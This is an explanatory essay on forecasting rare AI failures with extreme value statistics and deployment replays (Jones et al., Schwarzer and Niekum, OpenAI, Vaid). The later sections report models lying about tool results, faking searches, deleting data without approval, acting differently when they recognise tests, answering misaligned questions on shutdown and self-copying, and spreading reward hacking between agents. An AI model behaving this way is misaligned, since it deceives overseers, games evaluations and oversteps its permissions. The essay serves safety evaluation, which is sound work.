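Suppose the tester draws n independent scores from one distribution, keeps the largest, and repeats this many times. The distribution of these largest scores usually moves upwards as n grows. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if shifting and rescaling can make that distribution settle into a fixed shape, the shape must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages.

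A companion theorem, by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, covers all the scores above a high threshold u. Under the same condition, they approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(R > u + y, given that R > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the distance above the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). Each further unit of depth adds 10^ξ times as much to the score as the unit before it. The three systems in the table all score 10 at depth 2 and 12 at depth 3.

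| Family | Shape ξ | Steps in the score | Typical example | Score at depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0 | Equal | Exponential distribution | 18 |
| Fréchet | Above 0 (here 0.3) | Doubling | Pareto distribution | 40 |
| Weibull | Below 0 (here −0.3) | Halving | Any score close to a fixed maximum | 13.75, and never above 14 |

Both theorems describe a limit and don't give the depth a tester must reach before the approximation is good. The normal distribution, or bell curve, belongs to the Gumbel family, so a straight line should eventually fit its tail. The first row of the next table shows a line fitted through its values at depths 2 and 3 and extended to depth 6. The second row shows the same calculation with each score z replaced by e^z.

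| Score | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Line at depth 6 | True value at depth 6 | True depth of the line's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, from a bell curve | 2.33 | 3.09 | 5.38 | 4.75 | 7.4 |
| e^z | 10.2 | 22.0 | 57 | 116 | 4.6 |

The two scores rank every scenario identically, but the line overestimates how common high scores are on the first scale and underestimates it on the second, where scores above 57 are 26 times as common as the line implies. The tester's choice of scale is therefore one of her assumptions. If her score is only pass or fail, she has no steps to extend and can't use the method.

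### Where the tail begins

To use the generalised Pareto form, the tester has to choose the threshold above which scores count as part of the tail. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (Bai, Lam and Zhang, 2023) describes how this choice trades bias against random error. A low threshold leaves many scores to fit, which reduces random error, but it introduces bias because the limiting formula doesn't yet hold for some of them. A high threshold removes that bias but leaves few scores, which increases random error. With a small dataset, there may be no threshold that keeps both errors small.

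A standard large-sample formula puts the standard error of the fitted shape at about (1 + ξ)/√k, where ξ is the true shape and k is the number of scores above the threshold. If the true shape is zero and only ten scores lie above the threshold, the standard error is 0.32. The data could then barely distinguish the three systems in the first table, whose scores at depth 6 range from under 14 to 40. With 100 scores, the standard error falls to 0.1.

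Bai and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require choosing a family of distributions. They assume only that the density of scores keeps falling beyond the threshold, or that it falls at a slowing rate, and then calculate the worst tail consistent with the data. In their numerical comparisons, their bounds were correct more often than those from conventional extreme value methods, but looser.

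These bounds can be very loose. Suppose the true tail is exponential and the tester knows the density and its slope at the threshold exactly. A density that has the same value and slope at the threshold, but falls ever more gently from there, can still put almost half of the tail's probability beyond any score she chooses. Even for an enormous score, the depth she can guarantee is then only 0.3 units greater than the threshold's. Bai and colleagues tighten such bounds by adding limits on averages that they calculate from the scores above the threshold.

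### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues bring this theory to language models with a straight line, which amounts to assuming the Gumbel family. Their risk score is a transformed elicitation probability, and their method has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Assign the i-th highest an exceedance probability of i/(m + 1).
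4. Fit a straight line, by least squares, between the scores and the logarithms of those exceedance probabilities.
5. Extend the line to an exceedance probability of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores lie between depths 2 and 3. In the example below, p is one in a million at depth 2 and one in a thousand at depth 3. For simplicity, the line passes through only these two points.

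| Depth | Elicitation probability p | −log₁₀ p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (observed) | 1 in a million | 6 | −2.63 |
| 3 (observed) | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | −1.93 |
| 4 (forecast) | 0.03 | 1.5 | −1.24 |
| 5 (forecast) | 0.18 | 0.75 | −0.55 |
| 6 (forecast) | 0.42 | 0.375 | 0.15 |

Each unit of depth adds 0.69 to the score, which halves −log₁₀ p. The transformation keeps the forecast below 1, whereas a straight line in log p would reach 1 at depth 4. The forecast reaches 50 percent at depth 6.3, so about one query in two million would produce the bad answer more often than not.

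Small changes in the test scores greatly change the forecast. If p at depth 3 were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the forecast for depth 5 would fall from 18 percent to 1.7 percent. If p were one in 100, the forecast would rise to 60 percent.

Jones and colleagues explain their choice of family by analogy. A language model's loss tends to fall as a power of the effort put into training it, and searching more queries for the riskiest one also resembles optimisation, so the same kind of power law might apply. This is a reason to try a straight line on their scale, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight, and the accuracy of the method's forecasts is a better argument for using it.

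### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous information. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained a key part of the answer. They then used the token probabilities of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each) to calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer to each query, which takes far less compute than sampling responses.

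They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then forecast the score of the riskiest query in each deployment. They did this by fitting a line to the top ten test scores and, for comparison, by fitting a bell curve to all of them. The last row of the table is from a related experiment on how often queries exceed a fixed threshold. That experiment uses the probability of one key word in the harmful answer, with thresholds from 10 to 90 percent.

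| Measure | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss for the riskiest query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average miss in the depth at which p crosses a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The line predicted the riskiest query's probability to within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 percent of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of those misses would matter little in practice, because the probabilities were often tiny, some far below one in a trillion. Larger test sets reduced the average miss, which ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries and from 1.2 to 1.5 with 1,000, depending on the size of the deployment.

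With an average error of 0.8 units of depth, a crossing forecast to occur at depth 4 could easily occur at 3.2 or 4.8. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the error fell by half, so a large part of it came from which queries happened to be in each set. A tester with only one set can't reduce the error this way.

Counting only one specific answer as a failure defines failure narrowly, since a model can give the same information in many wordings. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response containing the key word as a failure. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 when the highest probability in the test set was used as the forecast. When no test query reached a 50 percent probability of failure but a deployment query did,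 the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time.

Sampling removes much of the saving, though. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 test queries produces 100,000 responses, ten times as many as answering every query once in the largest of those deployments. The method saves effort when the deployment is much larger, when the tester can read probabilities directly, or when she stops sampling early on queries that clearly won't be among the top ten.

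The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. They forecast how many system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned answer, using only test sets in which no prompt had done so. Their forecasts were off by about 1.05 units of depth on average, compared with 4.1 for the bell curve. The model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

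All these results depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution, and randomly dividing one pool of queries guaranteed that they did. Angell and colleagues' forecasts for unseen rewordings had the same advantage. The deployments were also small enough to check in full, so the experiments provide no evidence beyond about depth 5. Jones and colleagues seem optimistic in suggesting that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Going from 1,000 tests to 100,000 queries extends the line by two units of depth, and going to a billion extends it by six, so the same error in the slope would cause three times as large an error in the score.

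### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum break the forecast's error into sampling noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of scenario that the test set lacks.

Sampling noise remains even if the tail is straight, because the ten highest scores vary by chance. With 44 test prompts and 891 in deployment, the line extends 1.3 units of depth past the test set, and its root-mean-square error is 1.4 units, about as large as the distance covered. Part of this error is an average overestimate of 0.4 units, caused by the depths that the method assigns to the test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction for the overestimate, but the random error remains. Collecting more tests doesn't reduce the random error if the tester still fits ten scores and the deployment grows in proportion. Fitting more scores does reduce it, but the line then covers a longer stretch of the tail, so curvature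 matters more.

Curvature makes the forecast too high if the steps in the score shrink with depth, and too low if they grow. Schwarzer and Niekum measured five scores on real conversations from WildChat, including response length and a classifier's toxicity rating, and forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. Relative to the slope of each tail, the average error ranged from 0.3 units of depth too low to 1.1 too high. They suspect that several of these scores approach a maximum that the straight-line forecast exceeds, but their checks were inconclusive.

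Missing kinds of scenario always make the forecast too low. The dangerous kinds are rare enough to be absent from the test set but common enough to appear in deployment. In the earlier invoice example, a test of 1,000 invoices has a 90 percent chance of missing the handwritten ones that the assistant misreads, in which case the line describes only the other invoices. A deployment of a million would include about a hundred of the handwritten ones. If ordinary scores carry no information about the rare kind, no forecasting formula can correct the error.

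Forecasts erred in the same direction on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 English prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. When forecasts were based on 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

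Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that all their queries on a topic came from one model following one instruction, while WildChat mixes many users with many purposes. Real use is closer to WildChat in this respect, so a developer shouldn't count on the lower rate. But the WildChat test was very small, with 44 prompts, and covered only the first word of a response.

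### Training a model to be forecastable

No formula can predict a rare kind of failure from unrelated scores, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its tail follow the line. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far the highest deployment scores lie from it, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. They use a new split each time to keep the model from adapting to only one division of the tasks.

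In their language model experiment, the system prompt gives the model a secret password that it must not reveal, and each user prompt tries to extract it. A few prompts contain text that a search program has optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none of these, while the deployment of 891 almost always contains at least one. In the other experiment, an agent must cross a grid without hitting traps, and about one layout in 650 is full of them.

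In the password game, forecastability training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the typical error fell from a factor of 57 to 1.8. Training that simply lowered the risk scores cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. On the grid, forecastability training cut the squared error 14-fold, while ordinary training for higher reward cut it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better there only after a further correction learned from the training tasks, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for reward training.

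The password result is less useful than it sounds because training also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and nobody needs an accurate forecast of a probability that small. A gentler version of the training, designed to straighten the tail without moving it much, is a better test of the idea. It cut the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, where the typical error in orders of magnitude fell by a little under half.

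Training on a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. Schwarzer and Niekum report that in an early version without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent, so the model became easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. They now block any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. A gentler version blocks such an adjustment only if it would raise the score above its original value.

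The other case was their first twelve runs on WildChat. The held-out forecast error fell in all of them, and the chance of an offensive first word dropped by dozens of orders of magnitude. A tester who saw only the risk score would have concluded that the models were extremely safe. But the models now began nearly every reply with asterisks, and none of those checked gave a usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts. A penalty meant to keep the models close to their original behaviour was computed on the wrong token, so it did not detect the collapse. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method.

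A model might also learn to leak the password later in its reply, which a score based on the first token can't detect. In a test of longer replies, 8,064 from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model, the original leaked in 388, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained model leaked in none. By the clean-run formula, the trained model's result supports a bound on its leak rate of about 1 in 2,700, or depth 3.4, for the mix of prompts in the audit. The bound is weaker if leaks cluster by prompt, since each prompt supplied four of the replies.

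Forecastability training makes most sense for a developer who needs repeated forecasts for new tasks of familiar kinds. It requires deployment-sized sets of scores during training, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on the kinds of task used in training. Anyone judging such a model should ask for a forecast based on a score not used in training.

### Predicting collisions from near misses

Engineers who test cars can record how close a car comes to a collision in each encounter, fit a distribution to the tail of those records, and extrapolate to the point of contact.

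Suppose a car comes within two metres of another road user in one encounter in 1,000, and within one metre in one in 10,000. Each metre closer is ten times rarer. If that trend continues, the car makes contact in one encounter in 100,000, which is depth 5. Engineers would need only about 10,000 encounters to see the trend, while testing to depth 5 without a collision would take 300,000.

In their review of ways to reduce test driving, Betschinske and colleagues describe several studies by Åsljung and colleagues that did this with records of ordinary traffic. The predicted collision rates agreed with accident statistics, and the method required much less driving than a conventional test. But the estimates depended heavily on which measure of closeness the researchers chose and on the analysis settings.

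The choice of measure matters because near misses and collisions can have different causes. In the example, the near misses may come from a car that brakes late but always stops. If the car's sensors also fail to detect one road user in 20,000, and it hits each one, the true collision rate is six in 100,000, six times the forecast. There is a 61 percent chance that records of 10,000 encounters would include no such failure. A measure taken inside the system, such as how confidently it detects each object, might help predict these collisions when distance doesn't.

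Other proposals, including one by a co-author of the review, apply the same idea to emergency brakes that activate without cause. They score how close the system comes to braking unnecessarily, which requires data from inside the system. An outside tester can use only what she can observe, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian.

Betschinske and colleagues consider extreme value analysis very promising. The only significant threat they see to its validity is that the chosen measure may not satisfy the theory's conditions, and they found no agreed criteria for choosing one. They also favour research on a related method that splits a failure into a trigger and a response. For unnecessary braking, a tester would measure how often the system falsely predicts a collision and, separately, how often such a prediction makes it brake. Multiplying the two gives the rate of unnecessary braking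 without extending a curve, provided that both measurements apply to the current system.

Overall, they conclude that none of the ten approaches they assessed has both broad acceptance and a complete set of rules for valid use, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. This conclusion is more credible because the review's funder, a maker of driver-assistance systems, would benefit from less road testing.

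### Checking an extrapolation

The most direct check is to test forecasts against deeper data the tester already has. With 10,000 scored queries, she can forecast from a random 1,000, compare the forecast with the highest score among the other 9,000, and repeat this with new random splits. This shows the typical error over about one unit of depth. The splits share the same few extreme queries, so 100 repetitions provide much less information than 100 new datasets would.

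A random split can't show what happens when the test set lacks a kind of query, so she should also split by topic, user group or month. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum similarly drew test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and deployment prompts from the others. The typical miss rose from a factor of 57 to about 5,000.

She can then vary the threshold by fitting the line to the top 10, 20, 50 and 100 scores. A forecast that drifts steadily as she adds scores suggests a curved tail. On one of Schwarzer and Niekum's WildChat scores, which measures how improbable the words of each reply are under a model, the average error grew from 0.5 to 2.9 units of depth as they increased the number of fitted scores from ten to 500, though the forecast extended only one unit past the test set. Some drift is normal even for a straight tail, because the bias from sampling noise also changes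 with the number of scores.

Comparing tail families is just as easy and often reveals more uncertainty. In the worked example, the straight line gives the riskiest query in 100,000 an elicitation probability of 18 percent. If the steps in the score halve with each unit of depth, the probability is 1.6 percent, and if they double, it is 90 percent. All three curves pass through the same two observed points. With only ten scores in the tail, the tester usually can't rule out any of them, so reporting only the 18 percent would hide most of her uncertainty.

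The tester's interval should cover both the uncertainty in the fitted curve and the chance variation in which queries arrive during deployment. Even if the straight line in the example were exactly right, the probability for the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a 90 percent chance of falling between 9 and 49 percent. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements their method still needs. If the full interval runs from a harmless probability to an unacceptable one, the tester can't tell from the extrapolation whether the risk is acceptable, and she needs more scores or a method that deliberately samples the tail.

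No interval accounts for kinds of scenario that are missing from the data. With 1,000 tests and a billion uses, the kinds to worry about are those that make up between one in a thousand and one in a billion uses. The tester can look for them in incident reports, complaints and records of past attacks, then deliberately sample each kind and fit a separate curve to it. Suppose the main line crosses the failure threshold at depth 7. If a kind that makes up one query in 10,000 crosses the threshold in one case in 100, it adds one failure per million queries, and the depth for the whole distribution drops from 7 to just under 6.

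## Whether a score holds after deployment

A tester measures depth before release, on a base distribution that she chose or estimated. After release, users supply the scenarios, and their mix always differs at least slightly from the base distribution. How far the score falls depends on how much more common the failing scenarios become, which the tester usually doesn't know. She can still calculate the most that a given shift could lower the score.

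### The largest possible loss

Write b(x) for the probability of scenario x in the base distribution and u(x) for its probability in use. Suppose no scenario becomes more than G times as common, so that u(x) ≤ G × b(x) for every x. If p is the exceedance probability in the test and p′ the one in use, then

p′ = Σ u(x) ≤ G × Σ b(x) = G × p

Both sums run over the scenarios whose risk score is above the threshold. In units of depth, the bound becomes d′ ≥ d − log₁₀ G. If no scenario becomes more than a hundred times as common, a system at depth 6 still has a depth of at least 4.

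The loss reaches this maximum only if every failing scenario becomes G times as common. The opening example of the section on base distributions comes close. When the unusual kind of request rose from one in a million to one in 1,000, depth fell from 6.2 to 3.3, a loss of 2.9 compared with a maximum of 3. If only scenarios the system handles well become more common, depth rises.

The bound doesn't cover kinds of scenario that the base distribution lacks, because b(x) is zero for them and no finite G is large enough. If new kinds make up a share s of all uses, the tester can guarantee only that p′ ≤ G × p + s. Suppose a chatbot gains a calendar tool after testing, and one use in 10,000 involves it. The tester can then guarantee a depth of at most 4, even if she had tested the old product to depth 9.

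Almost no long conversation repeats an earlier one word for word, so in practice she has to apply the bound to kinds of scenario, such as refund disputes, and assume that the system fails as often within each kind as it did in the test.

### Why a small average difference proves little

Testers often use a single number to measure how much two sets of prompts differ overall. This number can be tiny even when the tail changes enormously. Suppose half of all scenarios become 10 percent more common and the other half 10 percent less common. The true depth then changes by less than 0.05. The next table shows the depth a tester could guarantee after this shift if the depth was 6 before it and she knew only one summary of the shift.

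| What she knows | Value | Lowest depth consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| G, the largest rise in any scenario's frequency | 1.1 | 5.96 |
| Chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio in use | 0.005 | 3.1 |
| Total variation distance, the share of uses that moved | 0.05 | 1.3 |

The last three measures are averages, and failing scenarios are only a millionth of the total. If they all became 100 times as common, the chi-squared divergence would rise by only 0.01. A statement that test and real traffic are "95 percent the same" therefore does not support any claim beyond depth 1.3.

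### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Nobody knows G before a release, but a developer can run a new model on recent conversations with the old one and count the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI, in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to that message.
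2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader model label each response for every known kind, and use the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including the traffic used to check the forecasts. It covered 11 categories of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The data exclude business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to only part of the models' use.

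The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. It then improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 category-release pairs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 units of depth.

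The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always common and others always rare. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, it is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a prediction that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

A fairer test is whether the simulation can predict change. OpenAI's usual launch tests include "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Both methods can forecast whether a kind of disallowed content will become more or less common. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92 percent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change. Over all 27 comparable cases,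 including those with little change, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rates no better overall than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which penalises forecasts by how improbable they made the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change that much, but large changes matter most for a launch decision, and the simulation helps with those.

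### Where the forecasts went wrong

The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Rates are per 100,000 responses. A positive error means the forecast depth was too high, which is the dangerous direction.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast | Observed | Error in depth, simulation | Error in depth, repeating GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
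| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and seven were too high. On average, the simulation overstated depth by 0.17 units.

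These errors could have arisen because the simulated environment differed from the real product, or because users sent GPT-5.4 different prompts from those they sent GPT-5.2. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on replays of its own conversations. Any gap between the rates in that replay and the real rates must come from the environment, and the gap between that replay and the one using GPT-5.2's conversations must come from the prompts.

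The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, or 0.4 units of depth. The team suspects the main fault was a difference between the environment's sampling setup and the live product's, and has since fixed it.

This result is encouraging for replaying traffic between similar models. But the four releases were successive versions of the same chatbot, and the paper warns against treating the result as evidence about a release with substantially new capabilities.

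Traffic also drifts while the model stays the same. For the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between deployments. For the categories that varied most, the change between deployments was larger. OpenAI updated its system prompts during these periods, so some of the weekly variation may come from those updates rather than from users. Whatever the cause, a failure rate measured in a model's first week may not hold in its third month.

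OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned that their biases are sometimes significant. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median environment error of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. It also said that OpenAI couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much since OpenAI made them.

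### The rarest failure a replay can find

The observed rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, or depth 4.7 to 2.5. OpenAI doesn't expect replays to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, or depth 5.3, which is not far below the lowest rate observed.

The floor is higher for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above 0.003 percent, or about one response in 35,000 (depth 4.5). At that rate, their 700,000 conversations should contain about 20 cases, with a 0.5 percent chance of fewer than ten. They assume that their automated audit always detects a new kind that occurs ten times. The evidence for this is one success on old data, where the audit would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations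 found no new kind of misalignment.

The paper says that a replay of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance is about 10 percent. It suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling, but says even this would fail if a new feature created a risk that old conversations don't reveal.

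### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat, or from 0.24 to 0.39 units of depth. Predictions based on WildChat identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, which outsiders wouldn't have, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, but that difference could be chance.

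*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, compared WildChat forecasts with real rates for five models. The correlation was 0.65, and 95 percent of forecasts were off by no more than about one unit of depth. In the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

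An outside auditor can therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot misbehaves in ordinary conversation. To do the same for an agent, she would need newer data that include tool use.

### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things. A developer can't let an untested model delete files on live systems just to check whether it deletes the wrong ones. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' replies, and gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to some services. They then showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them; 50 percent would mean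 that the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

One later result supports the method. A replay of OpenAI's internal coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases close to the predicted size when it monitored the model's real internal use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger replay, covering 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These rates give a depth of 3.2 for Astra and 2.9 for Sol, and a gap of this size is unlikely to be sampling noise. It is harder to tell whether Astra behaved normally, because its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic.

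### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, a test prompt and the same request from a real user are in effect different scenarios. Suppose a model fails once in a million times when it recognises a test and once in 1,000 times otherwise. If it recognises the test 99 percent of the time, its measured depth is 5.0. In real use, where it suspects a test 5 percent of the time, its depth is 3.0.

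Those percentages are realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the traditional evaluations, whatever their type, and wrongly flagged 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests. Most of the tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it flagged came from people trying out the model or doing homework. It flagged 5.1 percent of replayed conversations, about the same rate as for real ones.

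A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. A second measure counted how often GPT-5.2's reasoning dwelt on how it would be graded or monitored. This happened in 62 to 76 percent of runs on alignment tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. Replay removes most of that difference too, which is a strong reason to prefer it to hand-written tests.

The average rate may still hide a problem in the tail. According to a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention tests when a tool throws an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated runs. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misalignment. A model could therefore be most likely to suspect a test in the scenarios that determine its depth.

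In about 5,200 runs of its replay, Astra showed awareness of being tested. If it held back severe misbehaviour in just 1 percent of those runs, its count without that restraint would have been 86 instead of 34, above Sol's 73. OpenAI still found about 57 percent fewer severe flags for Astra than for Sol after leaving out every task in which either model said it suspected a test. That is some reassurance, but the comparison can't account for suspicions that the reasoning doesn't mention. Transformer quotes Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, as saying that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence either way.

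### Users who adapt

A replayed conversation contains what people wrote to the old model. Once people have the new model, they learn what it can do and ask for more. OpenAI names this as a major concern about its method.

A better model can score worse after deployment if users give it tasks that are more likely to fail. Suppose an old model fails on one long task in 10,000 and one short task in a million, and long tasks make up 1 percent of its work. Its depth is 5.7. A new model fails half as often on both, so its depth on a replay of the old tasks is 6.0. But users trust the new model with more long tasks, which rise to 30 percent of its work. Its depth in use is therefore 4.8, and its failure rate is almost eight times the old model's.

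A tester who reported separate failure rates for long and short tasks could have predicted this with a guess at the new share of each. She would have had more trouble predicting tasks that nobody had attempted before.

OpenAI's replay also stops after one response, so it doesn't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. Longer simulations didn't improve the forecasts in early experiments, but they might for agents that work with a customer over many turns. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with 140 million customers, tests its support agents against synthetic customers that respond to what the agent says. Across four versions of one agent, the simulated failure scores correlated strongly with the real ones, but four versions is a small sample. With 250 simulated conversations per version, even a run with no failures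 would only support depth 1.9. Nubank uses the simulator to decide which versions to put in a live trial, which doesn't require much depth.

### Failures that spread between agents

Agents that read each other's work can pass failures on, because one agent's mistake becomes part of the next agent's scenario.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. An agent could follow the instructions and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat. Some agents could see what their teammates had submitted.

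| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other work, alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Unmarked code from six neighbours, none of whom had cheated | 2% |
| Unmarked code from six neighbours, at least one of whom had cheated | 44% |

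A tester who ran these agents one at a time would report that 93 percent of them follow the rule. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the shared record, 6 percent followed the rule. The model and the rule hadn't changed, but a test of single agents never includes this kind of scenario.

A third of the agents copied the cheats they saw even though the reviewer approved only one of 172, probably because the rejected code showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents prevented more cheating than the reviewer's rejections did. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second.

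The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem didn't carry over to the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in practice, though they do happen. The Next Web reports that researchers traced more than 15,000 edits on a German programming site to OpenAI agents that were sharing ways to cheat on tasks.

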